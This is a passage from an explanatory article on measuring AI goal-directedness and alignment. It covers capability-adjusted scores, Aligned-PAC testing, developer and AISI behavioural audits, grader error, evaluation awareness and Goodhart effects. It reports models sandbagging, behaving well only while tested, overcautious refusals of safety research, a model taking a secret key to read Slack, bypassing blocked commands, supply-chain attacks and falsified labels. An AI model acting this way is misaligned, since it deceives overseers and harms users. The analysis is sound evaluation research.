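In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or actually build the towers while random errors and irrelevant text interfered. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a full score for them. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model measured each block fewer times when this was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse tower.

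Models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something more general than skill at one puzzle. The score also differed from plain performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but when it also had to plan the tower, it did no better than models that were worse at building. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its performance improved but remained far below what its abilities allowed.

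These results are from March and April 2025 and all come from block-building tasks. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's responses. Today's agents may therefore behave quite differently.

The score's accuracy also depends on models trying hard at the small tasks. If a model holds back on those too, its estimated ability falls and its goal-directedness score rises. In the earlier example, a model that could reach 8 but behaved as though it could reach only 5 would score a perfect 1. An operator could then mistake deliberate underperformance for full effort.

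Everitt and colleagues say they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect strong pursuit of a different goal. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short may take few measurements because of that training.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

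Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure, MEG, with a mouse that can turn left or right to find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. But MEG gives every path a score of zero in this case, which is reasonable when the mouse's choices make no difference.

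Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. All three goals would lead to the same run. The travel agent's bookings might fit "find the cheapest flight", "find the cheapest refundable flight" and "get a good rating from the customer" equally well. Adding conditions to a goal produces endless variations, and the observed behaviour may not distinguish between them.

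They also object that the standard models treat the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. This limitation would affect the travel agent, because it negotiates with other companies' software.

The researchers they criticise already accept part of the argument. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't establish a lack of goals. Xu and Rivera also start from Dennett's view that there is no fact about goals independent of an observer. The objection therefore most weakens unqualified claims that a system has a certain amount of goal-directedness. An operator can still use a score for one stated goal in one stated environment, and can track it over time if both stay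 the same. But operators who describe the goal differently can't compare their scores.

### From tested requirements to untested ones

An operator who can't write down a whole goal can usually write down many parts of it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) builds a theory on this idea, called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", learning is the standard theory of how well success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. Aligned-PAC learning also covers whether success on tested requirements carries over to untested ones.

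Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$ that scores mistakes, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations in which it applies, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. For the travel agent, one requirement might be that it misstates the refund rules in at most 2 percent of conversations about cancelled flights. The theory imagines a whole population $\mathcal{T}$ of such requirements, which together represent what people want. The quantity to minimise is the probability that a model $h$ violates a requirement drawn at random from it:

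$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\Big].$$

The thresholds prevent good results in one area from making up for failures in another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The model could improve its average score by predicting more accurately where people drive on wide, empty roads, even while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate threshold for hazard avoidance prevents better lane position from offsetting more collisions.

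Their most practical result is a pass-or-fail check. The tester fixes the model, draws new requirements at random, tests each one on new examples, and accepts the model only if it passes all of them. Let $\gamma$ be a margin by which a model may exceed a threshold before the violation counts. To be able to reject a model that violates more than a share $\epsilon$ of requirements by more than $\gamma$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of wrongly accepting it, the tester needs

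$$\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \text{ requirements and } \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \text{ examples of each,}$$

both rounded up. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5 percent and $\gamma$ at 0.1, that is 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 tests. This looks affordable, but the margin is generous. A model that misstated the refund rules in 11 percent of conversations would exceed the 2 percent threshold by only 9 percentage points, so the guarantee would not cover it. Cutting the margin to 1 percentage point raises the total to about 416,000 tests.

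The check can also reject an acceptable model. With 35 examples and a 2 percent threshold, a single mistake is enough to fail a requirement. If every requirement had this threshold, an agent that made mistakes in 1 percent of cases would meet them all, yet it would have almost no chance of passing 4,200 tests without a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantee limits wrongful acceptance but does not ensure that every good model is accepted. An operator could reduce this problem by using more examples per requirement.

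They also define a "mis-alignment gap", the difference between how badly a model violates requirements in the whole population and how badly it violates those used in training. They measure a violation by squaring the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. A large gap means the training results made the model look better aligned than it is. A small gap indicates good alignment only if the model also did well on the training requirements. Measuring the gap takes far more work than the pass-or-fail check. With the simpler of their two methods, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 14,000 new requirements and 561,000 examples. The other method needs fewer examples than the simpler one when higher precision is required, but they prove that no method can avoid a steep rise in the number of requirements in the worst case.

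The guarantees depend on strict assumptions. The tester must draw the requirements independently from the population and use fresh examples. The model must stay fixed, so an operator who repairs the agent after a failed test needs new requirements for the next test. Most importantly, the population must represent what people want. If nobody thinks of a requirement about deleting databases, the agent can pass every test and still delete one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

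The theory covers training less fully than testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a procedure that repeatedly trains models, putting more weight on the requirements they have met least well, and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. The procedure meets all the training requirements on average, provided that a single model could meet them by a margin and that each round of training works nearly as well as possible. They report no experiments and leave open when success on those requirements carries over to new ones, which is the central question of their approach.

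Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can certify an alignment property for every possible input to a sufficiently powerful system, and that a limited number of observations can't do so either. Aligned-PAC learning is compatible with these proofs because it gives only a probability for requirements like the ones tested, not a guarantee for each case.

### A high score for the wrong goal

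A system can be strongly goal-directed and badly misaligned. Suppose the operator wants the travel agent to choose whichever of two hotels suits the customer better, but the agent has learned to choose the one that pays more commission. In testing, the better hotel pays more commission in 90 percent of cases. After release, hotels change their commission rates and that figure falls to 50 percent.

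| Goal used to predict the agent's choices | MEG in testing | MEG after release |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel that pays more commission | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The hotel that suits the customer better | 0.37 | 0 |

The score for commission is the highest possible throughout, so an operator who searches for any goal that fits the agent's choices would find 0.69 both times and see no change. The score for the intended goal looks fairly high in testing, and an operator could easily attribute the shortfall to occasional mistakes.

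The capability-adjusted measure could be even more misleading. If an equally able agent that tried to please customers would also pick the better hotel 90 percent of the time, the commission-seeking agent gets a perfect score of (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1 in testing. After release its score drops to 0, although its goal and ability haven't changed. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

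The operator could have found the problem before release by testing the agent on pairs of hotels in which the worse one paid more commission. A check based on Aligned-PAC learning would include such pairs only if someone had written a requirement covering them.

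## What do behavioural alignment tests measure?

Developers usually test a commercial model's alignment by putting it in situations where it could misbehave, grading what it does and reporting how often it misbehaves. They rarely apply formal measures of goal alignment. The travel agent's score of 0.94 came from a behavioural test of this kind. Before treating such a score as evidence about the model's goals, an operator needs to know how many runs it is based on, how often the grader makes mistakes, which situations the test left out and whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

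### From a scenario to a published claim

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is its automated behavioural audit. An AI model called the investigator receives a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. To audit the travel agent, it might pose as a customer who wants a refund on a false pretext, then invent the airline's reply. Another model grades the finished conversation for behaviours that Anthropic groups into harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusals, misleading users, other concerning acts on the model's own initiative, and character traits.

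The audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covered 2,300 sessions and about 30 measures, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the test report that a developer publishes with a model). Its companion page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, reports a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

Like average regret, an average score can hide rare disasters. If 1.4 is a plain average and most sessions scored 1, it could come from 920 sessions that scored 2 or from 102 that scored 10.

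Public claims based on these tests usually rank a model against others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best audit scores of any model to date, across thousands of simulated scenarios. In July, Anthropic had already called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. Between the two releases, the company raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low" despite the record scores.

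External evaluators do not necessarily check the audit. Anthropic names the research organisation METR among the external evaluators of Opus 5.5. METR had ten business days of access to the model and studied whether it could dramatically speed up AI research, but did not try to assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026).

### OpenAI's separate tests

OpenAI reports failure rates for many narrower tests. One begins just after a reviewing model has blocked a command as unsafe. The tested model passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries something similar or gets around the reviewer. In another, the model faces extremely hard hacking exercises and a honeypot, an easier target that the model has no permission to attack.

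| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying it or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings at work | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | A substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions posted there | 52% | 0% |
| Office software, no confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
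| Office software, with confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | A severe flag from the monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every row, but its rates ranged from 0 to 19 percent. An alignment score that averaged these tests would depend heavily on how many of each kind it included.

The comparison also depends on the instructions that come with the model. The confirmation policy tells the model when to ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. Without this policy, Sol's failure rate on office software was 5.5 times Astra's, and with it the ratio fell to 2.7. The most relevant result in that test for the travel agent's operator is the rate of unauthorised transactions, which even with the policy was 4.3 percent for Astra and 7.4 percent for Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so customers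 should see lower rates in ordinary use.

The replayed coding tasks come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the new turn from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

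Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Based on this result and the tests above, OpenAI publicly claimed that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more severe behaviour. If the flags are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 30 to 69 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But flags for searching for credentials became more common, which the total does not show. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

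### Drift during a long task

A model can start with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving an agent an explicit goal and then exposing it to pressures that favour a different one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. These models are now old, so the result is more useful as a guide to running the test than as evidence of how far a current agent would drift.

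Suppose the travel agent has to keep a company's trips within budget, and hotels keep offering upgrades. If it stays within budget in 98 percent of its first hundred decisions and 80 percent of its last hundred, adherence has fallen by 18 percentage points, but the later decisions may have been harder. The operator can check by giving the last hundred decisions to a fresh copy of the agent that has not been through the session. If the fresh copy also scores 80 percent, drift does not explain the fall.

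| | Anthropic's audit | OpenAI's simulation | Goal-drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the situation comes from | A scenario that an AI investigator acts out | A task an employee once gave | A stated goal with pressure against it |
| What the tester grades | A conversation | One new turn | Decisions across a long run |
| Typical result | Score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behaviour | Share of tasks flagged | Change in adherence to the goal |
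| What it easily misses | Acts that no scenario makes possible | Changes that build up over many turns | Misbehaviour unrelated to the stated goal |

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 test sessions and sees no harmful action. An agent that fails once in a thousand sessions would produce the same clean record about 37 percent of the time, so the record can't show that the failure rate is zero. It can give an upper bound. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of failing, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

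$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3 percent, which allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million similar sessions. To lower the bound to ten failures in ten million sessions, the operator would need about three million clean runs.

Test runs are often less independent than the formula assumes. The operator's 1,000 sessions might consist of 100 scenarios with ten runs each. If the agent handles a scenario safely once, it will probably do so again, so repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, a standard approximation divides the number of runs by $1 + (10-1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$. The 1,000 sessions then count as about 180 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.6 percent.

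An upper bound on how often a model misbehaves may not hold when its instructions change. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17 percent. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent. The rate without the explanation was more than ten times that bound.

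Real use differs from the test by much more than one added explanation. Customers write requests that no tester thought of, some try to trick the agent, and sessions can run for days. Failures also come in clusters. If an airline redesigns its website so that the button for viewing a booking now cancels it, thousands of sessions may go wrong on the same afternoon. The 30,000 figure is therefore a ceiling on failures after release only if real sessions resemble the tested ones, which can't be established from the test.

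### Graders that pass failed work

All these rates also assume that the grader is right. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, checked an AI grader against known outcomes. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests for airlines and shops, and the final state of the database showed whether each agent had succeeded. The grader saw only the transcript. With general-purpose instructions, it gave these verdicts:

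| | Grader said "pass" | Grader said "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent failed | 9 | 43 | 52 |
| Total | 11 | 51 | 62 |

The grader passed 17 percent of the failed runs, and 9 of its 11 passes were wrong. Yet its overall success rate was 18 percent, close to the true figure of 16 percent, because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. An operator who compared only the overall rates would have thought the grader was accurate. In one of the runs it wrongly passed, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking was successful.

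Quinn and colleagues then had a program repeatedly rewrite the grader's instructions, using labelled examples of success and failure. The new instructions reduced the wrong passes from 9 to 6 of 52 transcripts. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. On a shopping test, the grader passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the old instructions and 22 with the new ones. One small model with 7 billion weights served as both agent and grader, so a stronger grader would probably do better, but an operator can't assume that without checking its verdicts against known outcomes.

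For a grader that flags misbehaviour, a simple correction applies if its recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are known:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{r - f}.$$

When misbehaviour is rare, small monitoring errors can greatly change how two models compare. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 0.063 percent of Astra's turns and 0.135 percent of Sol's. If it caught 80 percent of severe acts and wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of harmless turns, the true rates would be about 0.016 percent for Astra and 0.106 percent for Sol, making Sol's rate about 6.5 times Astra's. If it instead raised no false alarms but caught 80 percent of Sol's severe acts and only 40 percent of Astra's, the true rates would be about 0.16 percent for Astra and 0.17 percent for Sol, and Astra would hardly be an improvement on Sol.

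These recall figures are invented, but the second case is plausible. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the chain of thought, and it found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's severe acts. Astra still did better in OpenAI's tests of office software and blocked commands, so this is more a reason to doubt the size of the improvement than its existence.

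Graders can also share blind spots with the models they grade. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared two choices of investigator model and found consistent trends and no evidence that a model favoured itself. This reduces the concern about favouritism, but two models can still overlook the same problems.

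### Situations missing from the test

In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked the planted target, while Sol attacked it in more than half of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a much less favourable result for Astra in September 2026, when it tested the model on a different kind of unauthorised attack.

AISI gave the models difficult simulated hacking exercises after earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It checked whether they carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. AISI found that Astra did this without permission more often than previous OpenAI models. Other AI models simulated every tool, so no real system was at risk.

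Earlier AISI results in Astra's system card show how much the wording of the instructions mattered. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In some runs, Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust before submitting malicious code. It frequently considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning and then often went beyond them.

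Both tests involve hacking exercises and forbidden targets, but the honeypot test plants two services as targets, while AISI's simulation offers an apparent route to the whole internet. Astra's perfect record on the honeypot test is good evidence about attacks on targets like those two services. It did not predict what Astra would do when a different kind of shortcut was available.

Results can also differ between chat and agentic work. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and was then given safety training on chat-style conversations. It looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. An operator who asks the travel agent's model questions about ethics may therefore learn very little about how it handles bookings.

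Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment and distinguishes it from pervasive misalignment, which would appear in most settings. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

A model can look better on one test and worse on another, even within a single system card. Opus 5.5 had the best scores to date on the audit, which covers cooperation with misuse. But when Anthropic tested models as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others, so it may refuse less partly because it is more willing to help with security tasks of any kind.

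Some misbehaviour is first found outside alignment tests. AISI found agents behaving in unsanctioned ways while it was comparing two simulated networks for testing hacking skill, in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. All four kinds of behaviour depended on details of software or websites, and a simulated website has only the flaws that a person or the model running the simulation includes.

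### Is it alignment that the test measures?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. Many did not clearly define the abstract properties they were meant to measure, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Alignment tests share both problems, and alignment is harder to define than most properties.

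A model can have a low rate of misbehaviour because it lacks the ability to misbehave, whatever its goals. For example, it may be too weak to break into a honeypot. Weakness is an unlikely explanation for Astra's result, since Astra is more capable than Sol, but a developer who compares a small model with a large one should check that both could have carried out the attack. The developer can do this by asking each model to attack the same target with permission.

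Refusals cause a similar difficulty, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a test of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. If a model refuses 400 of 1,000 tasks and completes the rest honestly, the clean record covers only 600 runs, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate is 0.5 percent instead of 0.3.

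An agent can also behave well for the wrong reason, like the one that picked good hotels to earn commission. A travel agent that admits a booking error may value honesty, or it may have learned that graders reward admissions. A tester can tell these two motives apart only if the agent believes that nobody will ever see the error.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having another AI model read the tested model's chain of thought and flag passages that mention the possibility of a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo, reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run.

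In some tests, recent models show more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise they may be being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Apollo found such signs in 50.6 percent of Astra's runs. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, an older model. Given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

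These figures count only what a model writes, so they can miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. Different measures can also disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but results from Petri, a tool for automated audits, suggested the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong.

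The effect of test awareness on a score depends on how often the model recognises a test and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 0.5 percent, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 99 percent of them, the measured rate is 0.01 percent, one hundredth of the real rate.

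Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the activations linked to that recognition and running the test again. This raised blackmail attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 7 percent in the scenario described earlier. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's audit of that model found only modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. He adds that the method reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had little effect on awareness it did not express. The experiment could therefore understate how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would do the same with real customers, and the original scores would be fair.

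OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model seems to behave well because of its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. A monitor checks passing runs for this. OpenAI likens tests with a lot of such reasoning to tests whose questions a model saw in training, since a pass in either may not carry over to real use. It cautions that the monitor can only interpret the reasoning and can't establish that it caused the behaviour.

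Awareness of being tested can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If it attacks outside targets only when it rightly believes they are simulated, its attack rate overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. An agent that behaves recklessly in tests because it thinks nothing is real could make the same mistake on a live booking system. AISI is running further experiments on this.

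### More realistic tests

Deployment simulation starts from real requests, so the mix of tasks is realistic and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI checked the realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the replayed version of each task and asking which was real. Sol picked Astra's replayed version as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean that Sol couldn't tell them apart.

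The replayed tasks evidently still contain some clues that they are tests. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of them and Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, slightly more than the 53 percent in the full set. The awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though awareness they didn't write down still might.

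More realistic tests still have other gaps. The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI warns that the results are a poor direct measure of safety for outside customers. Each model wrote only the last turn of a conversation whose earlier turns were fixed, so the method can't show where the model's own earlier choices would have led. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level in 54,218 tasks, but even if it missed no cases, the statistical upper bound is still about 550 in ten million similar tasks.

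Anthropic has widened its own tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that they still have limits. A scenario modelled on an incident can show whether a new model would repeat a known kind of failure, but somebody has to discover the failure first. OpenAI built the honeypot test only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026.

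## Why do alignment scores fail when they become targets?

The travel agent's score of 0.94 describes one version of the agent on one set of tests. If the operator releases whichever version scores highest, or the developer trains the model to raise the score, the score becomes a target and can stop tracking alignment. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, before that wording existed. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

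That wording doesn't explain why the measure fails or how much optimization pressure makes it fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Choosing the luckiest version

In the regressional form, a high score partly reflects noise. Suppose the operator tests 1,000 versions of the travel agent on a few sessions each and releases the one with the best alignment score. That version is probably better aligned than most, but it probably also got easy sessions or a lenient grader.

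Let the score $M$ be true quality $G$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality behind a score of $m$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \, \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, the fraction is one quarter, so the same score predicts a quality of 0.75.

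Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because Bayes' rule can correct the forecast without changing which version the operator releases. Halving every score removes the forecast's bias but leaves the ranking unchanged.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general version of the formula and points out that expected quality under this model always rises with the score. Selecting harder therefore improves quality less than the score suggests, but never lowers expected quality. That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences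 in quality, the highest scores can go with lower quality.

In this invented example, the operator generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality and noise each have a variance of 1. In the last column, the grader also malfunctions once in 10,000 answers and gives top marks regardless of the answer's content.

| Answers generated | Quality of the chosen answer, ordinary noise | Quality with rare malfunctions |
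|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

With 100,000 answers, the grader almost certainly malfunctions on at least one, and the operator keeps an answer of average quality. Someone who checked the grader on 100 answers would have a 99 percent chance of not seeing the fault.

### When the relationship itself changes

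In the extremal form, optimisation reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between score and quality. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a grader's training examples, the grader may reward length without limit, and a model optimised for its score may write pages when a sentence would do. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The rule linking score to quality may be a simplification that fits well only in the familiar range, or the world may work differently outside that range. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and warns that the change can be sharp, so good results beforehand give little warning.

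In the causal form, someone raises the score by changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose agents that admit mistakes tend to be more honest. A developer who trains the travel agent to add "I may have made a mistake" to its messages will raise its honesty score without making it more honest. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when the developer understands the original relationship perfectly, because the developer's own action breaks it.

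The adversarial form requires a second party with goals of its own. If a travel agent wants to earn commission and knows that the operator releases only versions scoring above 0.90, it has a reason to choose good hotels during testing. The more the operator relies on the score, the more the agent gains by behaving well only while being scored.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders had no prior conflict with the officials, and the reward itself created the unwanted behaviour. The LessWrong post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional form isn't what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since in the regressional form the relationship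 between score and quality doesn't collapse, and selection only exposes an imperfection that was always there.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average total under the true reward function. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

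$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that improving it never reduces the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
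|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the order |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the order |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks attic and bedroom above the kitchen, which is worth more |

A proxy can leave out a room or ignore a difference in value without becoming hackable, but a small change in the true values can make it hackable.

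The safe cases in the table also assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half of the time, earns 0.5 on both measures. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1. The attic policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true value is lower.

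Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the robot is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with almost no randomness. But if it chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

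An operator who chooses among 20 finished versions of the travel agent is in the finite case. A safe proxy exists for that choice, but finding it requires knowing something about the true ranking. A developer who trains a model by adjusting billions of weights is much closer to the unrestricted case. The proofs cover only simplified environments with a finite number of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to a language model.

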